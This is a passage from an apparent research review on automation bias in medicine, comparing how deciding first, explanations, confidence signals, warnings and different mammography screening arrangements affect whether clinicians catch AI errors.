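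Overall detection can improve even if doctors lose some of their unaided skill. Suppose that doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients unaided and 36% with AI, and that relying on the tool cuts their unaided rate to 22%. Overall detection is better than before as long as they use the tool in more than 43% of examinations. But this assumes that the aided rate stays at 36% as the doctors' own skill declines. If the tool works well partly because a skilled person is also looking, the aided rate will fall too.

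The calculator comparison works because calculators are almost never wrong and almost always available. Even with a calculator, a nurse working out a dose can safely forget long division, but she still needs to estimate well enough to notice when a misplaced decimal point has made the dose ten times too large.

Some AI tools replace the same skill that people need to catch the tools' errors. A doctor must be good at finding polyps to notice one that the software missed. In a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that AI has done little to improve detection of serrated polyps, which can also lead to cancer. The American hospitals' adjusted results also showed no improvement in finding them. Doctors who learn to wait for the tool's markings could miss these polyps, for which patients most depend on the doctor's own skill.

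An organisation also has more reason to preserve a skill when the work can't wait during an outage, even if the tool rarely fails. A clinic can postpone most colonoscopies until the software is working again, but a pilot still has to land the plane.

Van de Sande and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that reallocation becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". That seems right, but it is hard for an organisation to work out which abilities those are before it needs them.

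### Does unaided practice help?

The usual proposal is to have people regularly work without the tool. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation. The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence for it.

The Polish doctors already did almost half of their examinations without AI, because the tool was switched off on many days of the trial. If AI caused their decline, that much unaided practice didn't prevent it. In Japan, where half of the rooms had no AI, unaided detection did not decline. Neither study compared doctors who had regular unaided practice with doctors who had none, so they can't show whether such practice preserves skill.

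The research on pilots gives better reasons for practice, since thinking skills fade without it. Casner and colleagues recommend practising these skills more often and suggest that computer-based simulators may be enough. But in their experiment, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. A hospital could make the same mistake by training staff on a few well-known AI errors instead of errors they haven't seen before.

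Practising without AI on real patients could also lead doctors to miss adenomas that it would have helped them find. If AI raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points, switching it off for one examination in ten means finding adenomas in about 0.8 fewer patients per 100. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations, marking what they see and comparing their answers with an expert's. They would learn what they had missed, which they don't find out on an ordinary day without the tool, and the hospital could use their scores to measure their unaided performance.

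## Do warnings, explanations or deciding first reduce the bias?

Reviewers who have kept their skills still have to use them on each case. Researchers have tried to encourage this by asking people to decide before seeing the tool's answer, showing them explanations or confidence ratings, and warning them that the tool makes mistakes. Each remedy has worked in at least one experiment, but the results are uneven.

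Many of the studies report only a total score, which can hide whether a remedy also stopped people from using right advice.

### Deciding first

A reviewer who decides first makes an independent check, meaning a judgement formed without seeing the tool's answer, and can change their mind after seeing it. The idea is older than AI, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people stop and consider alternatives. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions.

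Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They had 199 people look at pictures of meals, pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

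When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people chose that ingredient 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with the three forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with forcing. People working without AI got 49% of the same meals right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy.

Accuracy across all the meals was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, those totals imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. People followed wrong advice less often, but they also seem to have made less use of right advice.

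Deciding first did not differ significantly from waiting or clicking, so the benefit may come from any pause that gets people thinking rather than from committing to an answer. The forcing designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't, which is a problem for an organisation that wants to protect its least attentive reviewers.

People often find the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In the meal experiment, though, people rated the forcing designs only modestly more complex than the others (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) and were about equally willing to use both.

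*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy demanding thought.

### AI first or clinician first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders among 70 American physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They prompted a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's and point out where they disagreed. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group first answered using ordinary references, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

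The AI-first group scored 85%. The group that decided first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The 3-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

Physicians who decided first averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group. That difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to a clearer 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

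The trial is a poor test of protection against wrong advice, because the researchers did not insert any errors and the AI alone scored 87%. When the AI scores that high, almost anything that makes physicians rely on it more will raise their scores. Even so, after physicians in the group that decided first saw the AI's analysis, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, though it rose in 52.

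In the same trial, physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis moved towards those answers even though the researchers had told the model to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the chat included them and 3% of the time when it didn't. A tool that has been given the reviewer's answer is a poor check on it, so the software should withhold that answer until the model has produced its own.

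Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared the same two orders on pictures of skin. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name a wider range of skin diseases. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. However, when people saw the AI's answer first, the software hid it again before they gave their final answer, which may have reduced its influence.

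Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who got some images right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants by about 8 percentage points among the public, which could be due to chance, and by 19 points among physicians who saw a language model's explanations.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first, which goes further than the evidence. Without AI, the physicians put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. Someone with that success rate would get two images in a row wrong 78% of the time (0.885²) without deferring to anyone. The label therefore includes many people who just found the task too hard. The order may still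 have made a difference, but this is a noisy way to measure it.

### The heart-sound trial

In a trial published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested deciding first under much harsher conditions, with a tool that got steadily worse. The paper describes all 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were residents and 11 were more experienced doctors.

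Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones and classified each as normal or abnormal. They could replay a recording as often as they liked, and the screen showed a picture of the sound. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

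Half the participants saw the AI's label before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the label and could revise. Schlicker and colleagues expected this second group to catch more of the AI's errors.

Deciding first did not reduce the bias in this trial. Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten, and the two groups did about equally well overall. The answers people gave before seeing the label stayed about as accurate, and from the eleventh recording on they were better than the average answer given with the AI's help.

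On the last ten recordings, the group that decided first was right 52% of the time and the AI-first group 65%. This is weak evidence that deciding first did harm. Although the differences between the groups varied significantly from block to block (p = 0.037), the published spread of scores implies a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 27 points for the AI-first group's lead in the last block alone. The trial is reasonable evidence, though, that deciding first brought no large benefit.

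The AI had just got ten recordings in a row wrong, yet after the experiment only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported the malfunction.

People's confidence in their unaided answers also fell over the trial, even though those answers did not get worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system began to question themselves instead of the system.

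A real fault might be subtler than one that takes a tool from 90% to zero within an hour. The malfunction always came last, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. Participants had no patient to examine or vital signs to check, either of which might have given them more reason to trust their own judgement.

### Why deciding first helps in some cases

Reviewers who decide first have an opinion of their own, but they still have to judge whether to prefer it to the tool's. By the earlier calculation, a physician who is right 80% of the time and believes the tool is right 96% of the time should expect the tool to be right in 86% of the cases where they disagree.

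Switching to the tool's answer was therefore sensible for anyone who believed what the researchers had told them. But once the tool was right only half the time, it had a 20% chance of being right in a disagreement, by the same calculation. Answering independently first can't correct a false belief about how reliable the tool is.

This might also explain why the German dermatologists, who also decided first, mostly kept their right answers. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and specialists who think they are about as good as the tool have little reason to switch. This is only a guess, because the tasks differed in many other ways, but researchers could test it by telling people different things about the same tool.

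The kind of error probably matters too. In the meal experiment, the AI missed an ingredient that anyone who looked at the plate might spot. A heart murmur is harder to judge, and listening again may not settle it. Deciding first should help most against the weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult the evidence. It helps less when someone has weighed the evidence and still trusts the tool over their own judgment.

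Delaying good advice can also make it less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped if they came later. Deciding first therefore makes most sense where reviewers can judge the evidence well and a wrong answer from the tool would do serious harm. Reviewers may also enter the first thing that comes to mind if they know the tool's answer is one click away.

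### Explanations

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants and found that explaining a tool's reasoning often failed to improve decisions or reduce automation bias, even though seeing a bad reason should help people spot a bad answer. Explanations could make a system more acceptable to its users without making those users more accurate. Explanations that were too technical, too demanding or too simple could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

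Romeo and Conti's review excluded conference papers, where human–computer interaction researchers publish much of their work, so it may have missed relevant experiments. However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a separate meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Fluent explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In the skin experiment, members of the public saw either only a prediction and a confidence figure, or the prediction with extra information, such as an explanation written by a language model.

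| What the public saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence figure | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanations raised average accuracy because the AI was right on ten of the twelve images each person saw. On these figures, people would do worse on average with the written explanation than with the bare prediction only if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time. The explanations were still a poor safeguard, because they misled people when the AI was wrong, which was when people most needed protection. One explanation cited a harmless mole's mismatched halves as evidence of melanoma. Mismatched halves are a real warning sign, so a person without medical training had no way to tell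 that the explanation was misleading.

Physicians gained less from the written explanations than from the bare prediction (17.7 points against 25.8), though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. That may be right, since medical students doing the same task were more deferential. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they also had very little accuracy to lose.

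*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only if it lets the person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification however the tool explains itself. Anyone can verify a route drawn through a maze by tracing it to see whether it crosses a wall. But someone told that a mole has an "irregular border" still has to judge whether the border is irregular and how much that matters, which is most of the original task.

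Experiments support the theory. *AI Watchdog* summarises five, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. This matches the formula for when checking is worthwhile, because a good explanation makes checking easier, so people find it worthwhile even when the tool makes fewer errors. An explanation that takes as long to assess as the problem takes to solve gives them no new reason to check.

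Designers can sometimes turn one hard check into several easier ones. *AI Watchdog* describes another study in which a tool broke data analysis into steps and assumptions that users could edit. Users became better at verifying and correcting the tool's work. With a tool like this, a manager reviewing a sales forecast could question an assumed growth rate without redoing the forecast.

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians made better decisions when the model explained the reasoning behind its diagnosis, which helped them find and correct its errors. Prompting the model to reason step by step also made its answers 5 percentage points more accurate, so the physicians had better advice as well as better explanations. The researchers report that the effect of the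 explanations persisted in further checks. Radiologists can also compare a stated reason directly with the image, which fits Fok's theory.

### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows the reviewer which answers need the most attention, without explaining them. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, who ran the 2025 trial of AI-trained physicians, tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. In the new trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

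Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. Three language models from different developers had rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average set the colour. According to the trial's registry entry, red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green meant all three models were 100% confident. Anything in between was orange.

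Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the 2025 trial, errors in half of the recommendations had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so the signals may have offset roughly half of that drop. The comparison is rough because the second trial used a newer model and different physicians.

This is the best evidence that a remedy can help trained professionals who get wrong advice from a chatbot, but the result is hard to interpret. Qazi and colleagues tested the accuracy figure and the coloured light together, so either could have produced the gain. The total score also combines cases with right and wrong advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each, but some of it may have come from physicians making better use of right advice.

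The planted errors may also have made the signals look more reliable than they are. Other language models may easily spot a flaw that a researcher inserted into a recommendation, but they are less likely to spot a mistake that language models tend to share. One of the three raters named in the registry was the same model that wrote the recommendations. A hospital would need to test the signals on its tool's own errors.

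A confidence figure may not work as well when it comes from the tool alone. One version of the meal experiment displayed the AI's confidence in its suggestion whenever that confidence was low. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this version and one that showed only the explanation.

### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the tool makes mistakes. Such warnings don't eliminate automation bias, because it appeared among students whom researchers had told to double-check prescribing software and among physicians with 20 hours of AI training. These results don't show whether warnings reduce it.

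Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants judged whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light cells, a task most could do almost perfectly without help. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always on samples with the same mixture of colours. Participants then classified more samples without the AI.

The first experiment had 175 students. Those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors 13% of the time on the samples that the AI mislabelled. The figure was 20% for those who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% for those who read nothing about the AI's accuracy. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise the error rate than the accuracy rate. The results fit that advice, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant. The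 clearest difference was between students who read about the error rate and those who read nothing about accuracy.

The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and recruited people online.

| Error rate on the samples the AI mislabelled | Warned | Not warned | Worked without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI on | 17% | 30% | – |
| Experiment 3, AI on | 32% | 35% | 4% |
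| Experiment 3, AI switched off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

The same warning cut errors by almost half in one experiment but made hardly any difference in the next while the AI was on. Simply pooling the two experiments gives an error rate of about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. So a warning may help a little, but an organisation shouldn't count on it.

Warned participants did somewhat better after the AI was switched off. They no longer differed significantly from people who had never used it, while unwarned participants still did. But the difference between warned and unwarned participants at that stage was not significant, so this is only weak evidence that warnings stop people from learning a tool's mistakes.

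Most participants already knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of those who had received no warning said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the error rate at about 19% when it was 17%. A general warning adds little for such people because it doesn't identify which samples the AI got wrong, which is what they needed to know.

The warnings had one clear advantage over forcing. In the first experiment, information about the AI's accuracy didn't noticeably change how well people did on samples where its advice was right, possibly because the task was so easy. On a harder task, a warning could also make people reject correct advice they need.

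### What the tool itself can do

Developers can also change how the tool words its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with a simulated AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. They relied less on its wrong answers, but didn't stop entirely. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

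A language model's default wording can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people overestimated how accurate the models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.

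Expressions of uncertainty are useful only if they are much more likely to appear on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 notes and 50 contain a serious error. If it marks 100 notes as uncertain and 40 of the errors are among them, a reviewer can find most of the errors by checking a tenth of the notes. If it marks 100 notes at random, they will contain only about five errors, and the reviewer may feel falsely reassured about the other 900. If it marks every note, the marks don't help the reviewer choose which ones to check.

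Even good marking will probably make reviewers read the unmarked notes less carefully. In the first case, those 900 notes still contain ten errors, or one in 90. The tool assigned high confidence to these errors, so they may also be the hardest to spot.

Links to sources help in a different way, by making a claim easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people who used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, but they relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources. A link is most useful if it leads to the exact passage. A doctor can check one line of a transcript in seconds, but may not bother to search a 40-page guideline.

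The source also has to support the claim. Nelson Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines in 2023 and found that about a quarter of the citations didn't fully support the sentence they accompanied. Newer tools may do better, but a reviewer who sees links and opens none of them may feel more confident without having checked the claims.

A tool can also list what it did not check. This could be especially useful for omissions, which reviewers otherwise struggle to notice. If a drafted note ends with "Allergies: not discussed in the recording", the doctor knows to ask about them. The list should be specific to the case, because people will soon stop reading a standard disclaimer. It also can't cover gaps the software fails to detect, and its effect on reviewers still needs testing. Orson Xu, who led the skin study, told Columbia DBMI that a health AI should sometimes say, "You should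 not rely heavily on this answer."

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, around five values. They include human agency, and honesty and transparency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and OpenAI wants its models to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want. This could work against careful review, because a clinic that asks for short drafts without caveats may get them even if the caveats would have helped its doctors catch errors.

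Anthropic addresses reliance more directly in its equivalent document, the constitution for Claude. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic also wants Claude to be open about how confident it is and to avoid encouraging dependence that isn't in the person's interest.

The user's endorsement is a sensible standard for a private individual, but a weaker one for a reviewer who checks work for other people. A busy doctor might, on reflection, be happy to sign AI-written notes after a quick look, even though the patients who bear most of the risk would object.

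Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, but they are not evidence that the models behave that way or that users catch more errors as a result. To test the effect on users, researchers would have to give reviewers the same wrong answers with and without the recommended behaviour and compare how many they catch.

### Comparing the remedies

The experiments used different tasks, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. Few measured the time a remedy takes.

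| Remedy | Effect on following wrong advice | Effect on using right advice | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Forcing designs cut it from 64% to 48% in the meal experiment; deciding first gave no benefit in the heart-sound trial | Probably a small loss, about 5 points in the meal experiment | About 1 to 1.5 minutes on a case of 10 to 12 minutes |
| Explanations | Often no reduction, and an increase among the public in the skin experiment; a reduction where checking is easy | A gain among the public in the skin experiment | Reading time, repaid if the explanation makes checking quicker |
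| Confidence signals from other models | Probably a reduction; total score rose by 7.6 points | Unknown, because the total mixes right and wrong advice | Probably seconds per case |
| General warning | Errors fell from 30% to 17% in one experiment and from 35% to 32% in the next | No clear effect on an easy task | Seconds, once |
| First-person statements of uncertainty | A reduction, but not to zero | Possibly a loss if the tool hedges on right answers | Seconds per answer |
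| Links to sources | A reduction in one experiment with factual questions | Unclear | The time it takes to open and read the source |
| Naming what the tool did not check | Untested; should help most with omissions | Untested | The time it takes to fill the gap |

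## How can a tool be added without removing an existing check?

Suppose a person catches 80% of problems and a tool catches 90%. If the person still checks the cases the tool has passed as carefully as before, and their misses are unrelated to the tool's, they will find 80% of the problems the tool misses. Together they will catch 98%.

| Who checks | Calculation | Problems caught |
|---|---|---|
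| One attentive person | 0.80 | 80% |
| Two attentive people | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 | 96% |
| Tool and an attentive person | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 | 98% |
| Tool and a person who relaxes and finds 30% of the tool's misses | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 | 93% |
| Tool and a person who looks only at flagged cases and wrongly dismisses 5% of the true ones | 0.90 × 0.95 | 85.5% |

An organisation with only one checker does better in every row that includes the tool. But if a person reviews only the cases the tool flags, the total caught falls below the 90% that the tool would catch alone, so the only reason to pay for that review is to remove false alarms.

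An organisation that already has two attentive checkers needs more from the tool. If the two together catch 96% of problems and a tool that catches 90% replaces one of them, the remaining person must still find 60% of the problems the tool misses to match the original rate (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.96).

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often real people catch a first reader's mistakes. Four radiologists made the final decision on mammograms from 220 women after seeing the marks of a first reader, either an AI tool or another radiologist. When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second found it in 20 of 52 readings (38%). When the first reader had marked a cancer correctly, the second dismissed it in 13 of 316 (4%). The 38% is well short of 60%, but a cancer that one reader has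 missed is probably hard to see, so the result doesn't prove that the radiologists had relaxed.

### Shared blind spots

The 98% and 96% in the table assume that misses are unrelated. Suppose instead that neither people nor the tool can detect 5 in every 100 problems, while a person still catches 80 overall and the tool 90. An attentive person and the tool then catch about 94 together, and two attentive people catch about 93. The person left working with the tool now has to find only 26% of its misses to match two attentive people, but even a fully attentive person could find only 42%, because half of those misses are undetectable.

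Radiologists seem to miss some of the same cancers. In the Danish data from *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader caught 63.7% of cancers and double reading caught 73.9%. If a second reader were equally good and missed cancers independently, the pair would have caught about 87%. Some of this gap comes from arbitration, in which radiologists settle disagreements and sometimes dismiss a real cancer, so the gap overstates how much the readers' misses overlap.

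A tool can also miss the same things people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of one mammography tool. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But for interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds after a clear result, the figure stayed at about 45%. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at screening, so 45% could be close to the highest achievable figure. Still, a buyer who looked only at the first figure would overestimate how much the upgrade adds to a radiologist's own reading, because the tool mostly improved at finding cancers that radiologists already find.

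People and AI tools make only some of the same mistakes, which is the best argument for pairing a person with a tool instead of with another person. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examines 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those the human readers missed. The researchers chose these cases because of the disagreement, so the study can't measure how often both miss the same cancer.

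### Four ways to add a tool

Breast screening is a good setting for comparing ways to add a tool, because many programmes already have two people read every mammogram and missed cancers are often diagnosed within a few years.

| Arrangement | What the tool does | What people still do | How the human check can weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Responds after a person has answered | Read every case unaided first | They reject correct alerts, or rush because an alert will follow |
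| Alongside the reader | Shows its marks while the person reads | Read every case with the marks in view | They look mainly where the marks are |
| Sorter | Ranks cases by risk | Read high-risk cases more thoroughly, or more often | They skim cases ranked as low-risk |
| In place of one reader | Gives one of two readings | Give the other reading and settle disagreements | Nobody makes up for a careless reader |

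Programmes often mix these. A tool that sorts cases may also show its marks to whoever reads them.

An organisation can also keep every existing check by adding the tool as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested this. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any case that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had passed it. Triple reading did better than ordinary double reading. Because the radiologists did not see the AI's result during their readings, automation bias could affect only the meeting. But this arrangement adds work without saving any.

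### The tool as second reader

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, the largest test of a tool that responds after the person does. The German study covered about 460,000 women at 12 sites, and two radiologists continued to read every mammogram. Radiologists who used the AI software read each case first. If they called a case clear but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed them where to look again.

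After adjustment for differences between cases, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back about the same share of women for further tests with and without AI. The alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their minds 1,077 times. Of those women, 204 had cancer. Those 204 cases amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the alert could account for most of the increase.

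The benefit is hard to judge from the number of cancers alone. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never cause harm. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. It is also unknown how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

A second feature of PRAIM's software worked against independent reading by tagging 57% of the examinations as normal in the worklist, where radiologists could see the tag before they opened the images. They spent 43% less time on tagged examinations than on the rest, which is sensible if those cases are easy. But radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations (0.13 per 1,000), while the control group, who read without the AI software, found 25 among 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000).

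That may be a sign of complacency, but the evidence is weak. It rests on 45 cancers, and both groups sent about 5% of tagged examinations to a consensus meeting, which doesn't suggest that the AI group was clearing them without proper review.

The study was also observational, and the radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI software. Some read the normal-tagged cases with it and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a zoom feature they liked. The researchers learned of this from feedback sessions and had to change their analysis. Their adjusted results held up under many alternative methods. However, the team included employees of the company that makes the tool, and a randomised trial would be more convincing.

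People don't always act on an alert that follows their own answer. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) reports an online simulation in which 231 Turkish emergency physicians looked for collapsed lungs on X-rays, first alone and then with AI marks. The physicians initially answered "no" in 339 readings of subtle cases. After seeing the AI's mark, they ordered a scan in 211 of these (62%).

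If the person in the opening example accepted 62% of correct alerts, the pair would catch 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.62, or about 91%, well below 98%. The simulation can't show how many wrong alerts the physicians would have accepted, because the AI was right on every X-ray.

### Alongside a reader or in place of one

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and the number of women they called back did not change significantly. Showing radiologists the AI's marks while they read can therefore help, even though wrong marks mislead people.

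The same review reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). It advises against averaging the results of these studies, because some test a tool that helps a lone reader and others test a tool that replaces a second reader.

Replacing a reader also changes the work of whoever settles disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader with Google's AI. Pairs of readers then arbitrated as they would at work. After arbitration, one reader with AI caught 49.2% of cancers and two human readers caught 48.0%. Both figures look low because the total includes cancers found up to 39 months later.

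The AI halved the number of initial readings, but arbitrations rose by 53%, and by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. The researchers had excluded nearly 9% of women because the tool could not handle their images, which two people would still have to read.

The tool could have helped find many more cancers than it did. Before arbitration, the AI and one reader together flagged about 124 of the 371 cancers that surfaced later, compared with about 51 for two readers. After arbitration, those numbers fell to 31 and 21. The arbitrators had dismissed most of the extra cancers, along with roughly 3,900 false alarms.

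The arbitrators' scepticism was partly justified. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the cases where arbitrators overruled a correct AI recall, and in 36 of these the AI had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place. An organisation that replaces a reader with AI should therefore plan for more arbitration, and for arbitrators who need a good reason to accept its recalls.

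Telling reviewers whether an opinion came from a person or an AI may help them correct its errors. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't. Even so, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because this tool raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

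### MASAI and the case for removing a check

The Swedish MASAI trial is a serious argument against keeping every human check, because it improved detection and reduced workload while deliberately replacing the second human reading with AI for most women. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, about 90% of the total, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images.

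*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The protocol allowed the rate of interval cancers, the main measure, to be at most 20% higher with AI than with standard reading. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers, and a rise of up to 18%, just within the limit, remains possible.

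Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, with the same rate of false positives in both. This comparison favours any method that finds more cancers at screening, including harmless ones. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found more than two years after screening, or never. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which is some reassurance that radiologists weren't just finding more harmless growths.

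Unlike Uber and Robodebt, the researchers chose an outcome that would reveal the loss of the old check, set a limit in advance and kept a control group. At least one person still read every mammogram, and two read the riskiest. The researchers also published an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez describes as evidence that detection had not declined. An organisation that removes a check in this way has a good defence if something later goes wrong.

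The result doesn't justify removing the only human check, or show how carefully single readers will work after ten years with the tool. The trial also combined sorting with marks on the images, so it can't show how much each contributed to the benefit.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in this way. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls the technical requirement "a rather low bar", because in principle a region only has to connect the software to its existing systems. That helps adoption, but a region can also easily install the software without repeating the trial's measurement.

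### A procedure for adding a tool

None of these studies tested a complete procedure for introducing a tool. The procedure described here combines the better-supported features from those studies with judgement about what went wrong on the psychiatric wards and elsewhere.

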